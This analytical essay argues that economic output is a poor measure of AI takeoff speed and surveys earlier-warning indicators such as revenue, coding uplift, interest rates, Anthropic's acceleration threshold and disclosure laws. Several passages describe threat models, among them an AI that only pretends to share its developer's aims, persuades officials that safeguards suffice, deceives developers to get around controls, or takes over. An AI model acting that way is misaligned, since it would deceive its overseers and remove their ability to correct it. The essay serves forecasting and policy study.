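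The four rows may not be equally likely. A world whose output doubles in four years has probably used weaker AI for years, and its governments may have spent more on defense as a result. If that spending cut repairs from 12 months to nine, defenders who heard in January 2030 would finish two weeks before the attackers got their model. Defenders can test for this more directly by timing their own repairs than by watching GDP.

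## The case against output as the measure of takeoff, premise by premise

In the worked timeline, defenders who waited for output figures started their repairs far too late. One invented timeline can't show that this would usually happen, so critics of the output measure need a general argument. It has four premises:

1. What matters about the speed of takeoff is how much time people have before a point of no return.
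2. That point depends more closely on what AI can do than on how much the world produces.
3. AI's capabilities can grow a long way before output does.
4. Defenders can't use the time in between to protect themselves.

If all four premises hold, output is a poor measure of takeoff. The first three come largely from Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). The argument needs the fourth because a late signal does little harm to people who are already prepared.

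### Premise 1: what matters is the time left

Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before any visible catastrophe. It might be the day a misaligned system finishes training or enters use, or it might come years earlier if weaker AI pushes events off course. He thinks people are more likely to lose influence gradually than on a single day.

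Faster economic growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI progress. Kokotajlo compares using output to predict AI with using global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. Which effect comes first depends on two sums:

date of the point of no return = date of the dangerous capability + time it takes to do its damage

date of faster growth = date of the economically useful capability + time it takes to spread

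Suppose AI that could transform the economy exists in 2028 but takes five years to spread, so growth picks up in 2033. AI that could take over a government arrives in 2030 and needs one year to do it. The point of no return then comes in 2031, two years before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI came first. If that AI had spread in two years, growth would have picked up in 2030, a year before the point of no return.

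Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the point of no return and faster growth to come close together, since that person would have to show that both the capabilities and the delays are similar. That is fair, but it doesn't establish which comes first. He addresses the order by listing ways the point of no return could come before faster growth.

| Route | Why growth might come later |
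|---|---|
| Sudden self-improvement | AI gains all the important skills at nearly the same time, leaving little time to sell any of them |
| Political or military takeover | One brilliant system that costs $1 million a day might be enough, but growth needs AI workers cheaper than people |
| Neutralizing the opposition | A misaligned system only has to persuade officials that existing safeguards work |
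| People using weaker AI | A company or government that dismisses the risk uses AI to win the argument |
| Hoarding | Rival superpowers keep most of their best AI research off the market |
| Persuasion tools | AI damages public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve safety problems |
| Destruction | Causing a global catastrophe may be easier than accelerating the world economy |
| Rapid research | A dangerous system arrives before earlier, useful ones have spread |

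The length of the list is weak evidence, because several routes overlap and someone could list as many ways for growth to come first. Kokotajlo himself says growth might pick up years before the point of no return. Of these routes, rapid research has the most support in current data. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply, while most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect of AI on productivity.

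A common objection to the premise is that nobody can observe a point of no return, whereas statisticians publish GDP figures. Kokotajlo replies that people should sharpen their definition of what they care about instead of settling for a precise definition of something else. This is a good reason to care about the point of no return, but it doesn't provide an indicator to watch.

Whether premise 1 holds also depends on why someone is measuring takeoff. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue cares about output for its own sake, but for anyone trying to reduce the risk from AI, the premise is close to true by definition.

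### Premise 2: danger follows capability more closely than output

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they later restated the thesis as the claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. In their view, institutions can intervene at many points between a new capability and its effects, so the speed of AI development matters less than it seems. They expect the effects to be slow even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

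One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make institutions cautious about relying on AI for important decisions, and the two researchers found that many still used decades-old statistical methods.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot today, and in one study 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure doesn't show how often they used it or whether patients did better. The paper also argues that only a few users, mainly AI companies, governments and armed forces, have to adopt AI quickly for it to become dangerous. AI companies face little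 regulation of their internal work and know how to use their own models.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded much of premise 2 for deliberate misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that they predict slow effects on jobs because they expect AI to diffuse slowly, but that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt it. Their case against alarm about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

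The attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in late 2026 fit this distinction. The attackers used cheap open models and had no workforce to retrain. Biological attacks are different, because a capable model isn't enough without materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can make each of these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A developer could also lose control of a model that has no customers and is deployed only for the developer's own research. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI Futures Project forecasters agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the speed of development hardly matters.

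In the statement, all five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but within a year companies' internal models had settled long-standing problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself recursively. METR judges that AI explains most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, which would be a step toward recursive self-improvement, though people still do much of the work.

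Gradual early effects are also a poor guide to later ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Premise 2 therefore holds for hacking and for loss of control inside an AI developer, but less well for attacks that need laboratories or factories.

### Premise 3: capability can run well ahead of output

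Training the best models is expensive, and investors want to be paid back. Christiano argued from this that large economic effects should come before AI that could take over the world. If a company can raise some amount of money to train such an AI, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train a weaker AI that could transform the world, and earning enormous profits from it for six months.

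In a debate about his essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed how large those effects would be. Christiano put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before the most dramatic changes, with revenue probably in the trillions too. Google was then about 1 percent of the American economy, and he pictured Google and its peers growing to 10-20 percent. He found it easy to imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before superintelligence, whether he listed possible applications or extrapolated growth for five to ten years.

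AI revenue might reach trillions of dollars and still barely raise world economic growth. If the AI market grew from about $200 billion today to $2 trillion over four years, and AI were worth only what customers paid for it, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth. If it were worth ten times its price, it would add about 2.4 points a year. People would notice that, but output would still be nowhere near doubling. Investors could therefore earn enough to pay for ever larger training runs without the four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires.

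The objection also depends on how much time is left. If AI sales tripled every year from August 2026, they would reach about $600 billion in August 2027 and more than $5 trillion in August 2029. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human researchers during 2027. Christiano thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive in the 2030s, which would leave more time for revenue to grow.

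Yudkowsky replies that regulation may block most of AI's economic effects until AI is powerful enough to get around it. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if trials and approval take years. Perfect translation software would not abolish trade barriers or immigration limits. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he has seriously said that the world could end before ordinary buyers can get self-driving cars. In his account, the company that builds the fatal system could also have built the car, but regulators would have approved the car a few years too late. Economic growth would stay near its usual rate until the world ended.

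Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and power lines, and that probably not every country would refuse to build them. Yudkowsky thought governments were more alike than that, since the whole developed world rejects open borders. But one permissive country would be enough to make AI's effects visible. If a country with a tenth of world output doubled its production in a year while the rest grew by 3 percent, world output would grow by 12.7 percent, which is far from a doubling but clearly above ordinary growth.

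Events since 2021 have favored Christiano and Yudkowsky on different points. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might start with less than $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually, which would have meant at most about $320 million by 2026. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated field like coding. Coding agents may have set off the 2026 surge that took OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate above $100 billion. The surge fits both Yudkowsky's view of where AI can earn money quickly and Christiano's expectation that AI would earn a great deal before it could take over.

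Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate 30 percent of human tasks, and by then it could probably do something disastrous. That threshold looks too high. He counts growth of about 9 percent a year as noticeably faster, and in the bottleneck model described earlier, with an elasticity of one half and unlimited machines, AI could produce that much growth by taking over about 4 percent of tasks in a year. His reply works better if AI spreads slowly, because AI could then be capable of doing 30 percent of tasks while firms use it for very few.

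Kokotajlo and Christiano have discussed the essay but haven't resolved their disagreement. A later version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier ones, so companies could deploy them widely before substantially better versions existed. The spread of the coding agents supports his view of how fast a product can be adopted, but the 2026 surveys don't yet show the effect on productivity.

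The order could also depend on policy. Kokotajlo's team has since published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to prevent runaway self-improvement. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as delaying superintelligence until 2040 while economic growth still roughly doubles every year. In that scenario, output would accelerate long before superintelligence. Premise 3 is only that capability *can* run ahead of output, and that holds. Nobody has shown that it must, or that AI companies' revenue will stay small in the meantime.

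### Premise 4: defenders can't use the lead time

Mozilla's use of Claude Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox is a counterexample to premise 4. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a general reason to expect more counterexamples. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, for instance by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Attackers could also download these tools, but the tools came to be used mainly for defense because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

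Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim this happened painlessly. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI, and want governments to pay for testing and repairs there. They also doubt that the American government is good at this work, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. So their objection shows that defenders could use the lead time, but leaves open whether they will.

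Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about how people respond to warnings. A society can be alarmed for years and still neglect the measures that would help most. During the Covid pandemic, for example, everyone knew about the danger, but once rich countries had most of the vaccines they needed, they did not rush to build more vaccine factories for everyone else.

The objection that a richer world could afford better defenses conflicts with premise 3. If capability runs ahead of output, the extra wealth arrives after the danger. Defenders would have to rely on AI itself, and Yudkowsky's point about regulation suggests that some of them could. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* argues that rules which keep AI out of housing or medicine probably won't keep it out of AI safety research. Safety researchers could therefore have very strong tools while growth was still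 ordinary. Hospitals also need defending, but heavy regulation may keep them from using such tools.

Early access to a model helps less when the model itself is the danger. A bank can use a new model to search its software for flaws, but if the model is deceiving its developer, sending copies to more organizations adds to the risk. Outsiders would then need information about how the model behaves, which is one reason the joint statement in Asterisk calls for test results and safety incidents to be made public quickly.

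Premise 4 is false as worded. A weaker version is plausible, in which defenders will use some of the lead time and the slowest or poorest of them will often run out of it.

### Two scenarios with crossed labels

Kokotajlo wrote two scenarios in which output is a misleading measure of how fast takeoff is. He calls a takeoff slow if, before the point of no return, people get warnings, take the risk seriously and face a variety of AI systems from many developers. Christiano's test gives each scenario the opposite label from Kokotajlo's definition.

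In the first scenario, companies demonstrate useful AI years before it spreads widely enough to affect world growth. Weaker systems make large profits, smaller failures alarm the public, and many developers remain closely matched. Then one of them creates a human-level system that only pretends to share its developer's aims. The system neutralizes its opposition in much less time than it would take to change the economy. AI research then accelerates so sharply that far more powerful technology exists before the earlier robots and self-driving cars have spread. Annual growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent, so output quadruples in a year without first having doubled over a four-year period.

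In the second scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centers and works with a leading company to scale up existing designs. They produce a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is good at science and at predicting people, and it soon persuades officials that a few safeguards will be enough. After this point of no return, high costs, scarce computing power and the remaining restrictions limit economic growth. World output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

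| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's label | Slow | Fast |
| Christiano's label | Fast | Slow |
| Warning before the point of no return | Years | Very little |
| World growth before the point of no return | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| World growth afterward | Jumps to 300% a year | Accelerates gradually |

The costs in the second scenario are plausible. Running one copy of the system continuously would cost about $88 million a year, which a large government could easily afford. To replace workers who cost $50 an hour, its price would have to fall 200-fold. Even if the price fell tenfold every year, that would take 2.3 years.

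The row for growth before the point of no return counts against the output measure more than the crossed labels do. People can apply Christiano's test only in retrospect, but in these scenarios even someone tracking growth in real time would see the same ordinary figures whether the world had been getting warnings for years or was about to be taken by surprise.

Both scenarios assume that an AI could neutralize its opposition fairly easily. In 2020 Kokotajlo described that opposition as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. By 2026 Britain and the United States had government centers for testing AI, and companies were publishing risk reports that outsiders criticized, so an AI would now have more people to persuade. The scenarios show that output and danger don't have to rise together, but they give little idea of how likely the two are to diverge.

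### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the expansion of the European empires. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from around 1760, and on the graph he used, growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 it was too late for anyone else to do much about European dominance. Conquest could also be quick, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years.

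Christiano objected that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. The table compares his population figures with the estimates of world output that Kokotajlo used in reply.

| Period | World output, per year | World population, per year | Spain's population, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000-1500 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| 1500-1700 | 0.27% | 0.18% | 0.13% |
| 1700-1820 | – | 0.41% | 0.28% |

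Even on Kokotajlo's figures, output grew more than twice as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the previous five centuries. The British population figures given earlier show a similar acceleration. Kokotajlo answered that estimates for individual centuries vary widely, so an observer would not have recognized a new era until about 1700, and by then the point of no return had passed.

Christiano then described a modern equivalent of the episode. American output would double in 15 years and again in seven. A cautious observer would not announce a new era until the end of the second doubling, although life would clearly have become strange before then. This scenario would not surprise Christiano. Kokotajlo concluded that their disagreement might be small, and that the precedent was weaker evidence than he had thought for a wide gap between output and the point of no return.

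The precedent has other limits. Britain conquered most of India after 1750, and European powers divided up most of Africa after 1880, when industrial growth was well under way. Growth also started in a few countries, so an acceleration that would have been visible in British figures was not visible in world output. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world output. The precedent is therefore stronger evidence for a lag in world output than for the broader claim that economic data in general would give no warning.

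### Poor for timing, incomplete for takeoff as a whole

Without premise 4, the argument no longer shows that a takeoff with slow output growth must leave defenders too little time. But the first three premises are enough to make output a poor measure of how much time is left. They hold when an attacker or an AI system can act quickly, and dangerous AI can then coexist with ordinary growth.

Output works better as a measure of takeoff as a whole. Takeoff includes the transformation of the world, and a world whose output doubles in four years has changed enormously, whatever happens inside AI companies. Output is still an incomplete measure of that transformation, because it omits capabilities that people haven't yet used and harms that aren't traded in markets.

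How reassuring normal growth should be depends on how likely the danger is to arrive before growth speeds up. Suppose someone puts the chance of a point of no return within three years at 30 percent, then learns that growth this year was normal. Suppose also that normal growth had a 95 percent chance if no such point was near. If Kokotajlo is broadly right, normal growth might have had a 90 percent chance even with the point near, and the estimate falls only to 29 percent. If Christiano is broadly right, normal growth might have had only a 30 percent chance with the point near, and the estimate falls to 12 percent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the same GDP report can reasonably reassure one person and leave another almost as worried as before.

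## Indicators that could give earlier warning

Company revenue, investors' expectations, the pace of AI research and reports on unreleased models can all change while economic growth still looks ordinary, so people who expect GDP to move too late can watch these instead.

### Revenue and coding uplift

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, and it can multiply while AI is still too small to affect GDP. But companies don't report it any faster than governments report output. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion appeared in an amended securities filing on November 2, four days after BEA's first GDP estimate for the same quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The second-quarter figure, $11.5 billion, came out six weeks after the quarter ended, when Lipschultz and Metz (2026) described documents Anthropic had shown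 prospective investors.

According to those documents, second-quarter revenue was at least 14 times its level a year earlier. Revenue then grew by 48 percent from the second quarter to the third, a rate that would multiply it by 4.8 over a year. Both figures are correct, but extrapolating the first gives about three times as much revenue a year later as extrapolating the second.

Revenue also leaves out a company's use of its own models. If a company short of computing power moves a fifth of its computers from customers to research, sales may stall just as research speeds up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, a period in which METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before. Whatever caused the slowdown, anyone watching only revenue would have drawn the wrong conclusion about research.

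The AI Futures Project tries to forecast capability from revenue. In its August 2026 update, it found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The project extends that curve, then guesses how much revenue the leading company will have when it first gets an automated coder. It assumes revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a revenue guess that is wrong by a factor of five moves the forecast date by about 11 months.

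They give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate the part above 1:

time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the final uplift at 20, with a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the current uplift and the doubling time.

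| Current uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of the range in a METR study) | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026) | 9 months | 13 months |

METR thinks its study's figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The survey figure may be too high, because it relies on people's own estimates. Uplift is closer than revenue to what forecasters want to know, but they can't yet measure it well enough to predict a date to within a year.

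Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is some reason for confidence, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate measurements because he chose the inputs to all three.

### Capital spending and interest rates

Companies order computing power long before they use it, so their spending plans show what they expect from AI. Rijo puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Such commitments make sense only if the company expects to become several times larger. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

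Investors learn of these commitments through company filings, often years before all the computers are running. The signal comes early because it reflects companies' expectations, which may be wrong. A company may also build because it fears a competitor will, even if it doubts either company will earn the money back.

Real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, reflect the beliefs of far more people. Suppose people expect AI to make them much richer in ten years. They have little reason to save for a time when they will have plenty, so more of them want to borrow and fewer want to lend, and interest rates rise. The same happens if people expect AI to kill everyone, because savings would then be useless. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, make this argument using the standard theory of asset prices. A simple version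 is

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *h*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. The number γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

With impatience of 1 percent, γ of 1 and growth of 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone expected consumption to double in four years, the rate would be about 20 percent. If they expected 2 percent growth and a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, the rate would be 8 percent.

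Interest rates should rise even if people think a takeoff is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that consumption doubles next year, and that otherwise it grows by 2 percent. When γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If we ignore impatience, a promise of a dollar next year is worth 0.9/1.02 + 0.1/2, or about 93 cents, today. That implies an interest rate of 7.3 percent.

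Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. By July 2026 Stanford's Takeoff Tracker counted real rates as mild evidence of takeoff. Rates are still far below the 20 percent that a widely expected four-year doubling of economic output would imply, so most investors either don't expect one soon or aren't acting on the expectation.

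Interest rates are the fastest of these indicators because bond prices change every trading day. They are hard to interpret, however, because government deficits and borrowing for data centers can also raise them. Rates can also rise sharply on beliefs alone. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI labor to go to people in proportion to their wealth, and so compete to accumulate wealth before it arrives. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to 10-16 percent before any breakthrough happens, compared with about 3 percent without it.

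Interest rates might even fall. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mostly creates new and better goods, such as a cure for aging, a dollar could buy far more value in ten years than it can today. People would then want to save more, so interest rates could be low even if everyone expected a takeoff.

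### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of research

An AI company can watch its own research directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic considers it met if:

- it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models;
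- automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling; and
- continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The threshold also counts as met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At the doubled rate, one year has to bring the 81-fold gain that normally takes two.

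*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic told investors in successive filings with what it published elsewhere. Several judgments about the threshold came out within two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
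| November 6 | Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it |
| November 9 | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, but calls this uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of the progress it expects |

The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where research is heading. Unlike Anthropic, which based its decision on future models and its overall pace, Cotra thinks the progress already observed was enough. METR's range for the acceleration includes values above and below two, so the data allow either view. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned in mid-July toward thinking that the company was still below the threshold, but Cotra had three more months of data.

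An acceleration takes time to show up in observed progress. If a company's models had been gaining 14 index points a year and began to gain 28, they would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. A single good model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, can produce a gap that size even if the trend hasn't changed. Anthropic can act sooner by relying on forecasts, but outsiders can't check them. It hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when it expects it, and its redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

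Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. Semafor reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it couldn't be sure its AI would be safe. Its current plans include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search those records for security threats, and attempting ambitious security projects. On November 10, the company was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. The threshold also doesn't identify a particular danger, so a hospital would learn that AI was improving quickly but not which of its systems to repair.

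### What companies must disclose about unreleased models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use of AI models. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, which can include an unreleased model deceiving its developer to get around controls. But the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and a company must publish a report on a specific model only when it releases that model.

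New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law in many respects but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether research on the next commercial model is "essential". The Act can still give officials early notice of the size, though not the capabilities, of a model meant for sale, because its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will use more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

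In March 2025 METR advised the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research, and to consider making them report training runs above a certain size. It also wants developers to share more about the capabilities of models they haven't released, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The most sensitive details could go only to governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. METR acknowledges that such rules might expose commercial secrets or discourage companies from looking for risks they would have to report.

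A more drastic proposal, from Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, would remove the gap between internal and public models by letting AI companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's index. If a point means roughly the same as on Epoch's index, that is about four months of progress at 14 points a year, or two months at twice that pace.

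Brinton's rule would let outsiders see the models that are speeding up research. But it would also give companies a reason to release a dangerous model early, since they couldn't use it for research until they did. Defenders would then lose the months of private access that Mozilla used to repair Firefox.

More disclosure helps only if outsiders can check it. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify or disprove. A quarterly statement that "the risk remains low" gives little warning if nobody has agreed what evidence would make the risk "high".

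### Kokotajlo's five conditions

Kokotajlo proposed replacing the output definition altogether. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he defines takeoff as slower the more fully the world meets five conditions in the "crucial period", the time leading up to the first major point of no return:

- **Warning shots:** smaller failures happen first, and people can learn from them.
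- **Varied systems:** the important AI systems differ from one another, so they are less likely to share a flaw.
- **Awareness of risk:** many more people are much more worried about AI.
- **Many competing projects:** no small group of developers has most of the progress.
- **General upheaval:** important events come quickly, and new technology has changed the strategic situation.

Some of these indicators were visible in late 2026, while economic growth was still ordinary. Cotra describes a wave of incidents involving misaligned AI, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training. METR's *Updates* lists testimony that METR's president gave to the US Senate in September about a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These events are evidence of a slower takeoff by Kokotajlo's definition, although takeoff was speeding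 up at the same time by most capability measures.

The conditions are hard to combine. If there are many warning shots but only two serious developers, the definition doesn't specify how slow the takeoff is. More reported incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest. Competing projects prevent any one company from dominating, but they can also push all of them to move faster. People can identify the crucial period only after it has ended, so a takeoff can't be conclusively classified under Kokotajlo's definition, or Christiano's, until then.

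### New names for slow and fast takeoff

Other people would keep the existing ideas but rename them. Readers of the post that called "slow takeoff" a terrible term suggested several alternatives. "Smooth" and "sharp" describe whether progress comes in small steps or sudden jumps, which is closer to what Christiano meant. A smooth takeoff can still be short. If the first transformative AI needs a third as much computing power as superintelligence, developers could get from one to the other in a year of steady growth.

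"Long" and "short" would describe that interval directly, but people might confuse them with long and short timelines, which are about when takeoff begins. Another reader suggested "economic" and "atomic" takeoff. In an economic takeoff, rapid growth comes before AI can take over. In an atomic one, AI first does something physically decisive, such as releasing a virus or disabling every computer chip it doesn't control. These names are unfamiliar, but they distinguish takeoffs by the order of events, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

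Kokotajlo admits that his definition of takeoff speed is imprecise, but thinks relevance matters more than precision. That is right for someone deciding when to start repairs, but people who want to settle a bet or write a law need a number. Christiano's test gives them one, though they first have to agree on how to value AI research. Anthropic's threshold includes a number, two, but it also depends on words such as "expect" and "plausible", and informed people have already disagreed about whether the company has crossed it.

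Teige (2026), in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control*, argues that governments should require safeguards now, because waiting for certainty would set an impossible standard of proof. The case for acting on an imprecise signal is strongest when a false alarm does little harm, as when a misleading warning leads a hospital to install patches faster. A government could lose a great deal by halting AI development because bond yields have risen, so it should want several indicators to agree first.

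| Indicator | How soon people know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | About five or six weeks after the quarter | Misses internal use, and can slow while research speeds up |
| Coding uplift | When a company publishes a survey or experiment | Estimates of its current value differ by a factor of three or more |
| Capital commitments | When companies file reports, often years before the computers are all running | Show what companies expect, which may be wrong |
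| Real interest rates | The same day | Many other causes, and some kinds of growth might lower them |
| Pace of AI research | After several months, or earlier if the company uses forecasts | The company holds most of the evidence |
| Reports on internal models | 72 hours to 15 days for incidents; about three months for California's risk summaries | Officials may see them when the public can't |
| Kokotajlo's five conditions | Some signs at once, the final label only in retrospect | No agreed way to combine them |
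| US GDP, for comparison | A month after the quarter for the first estimate | Moves only after AI has spread through the economy |
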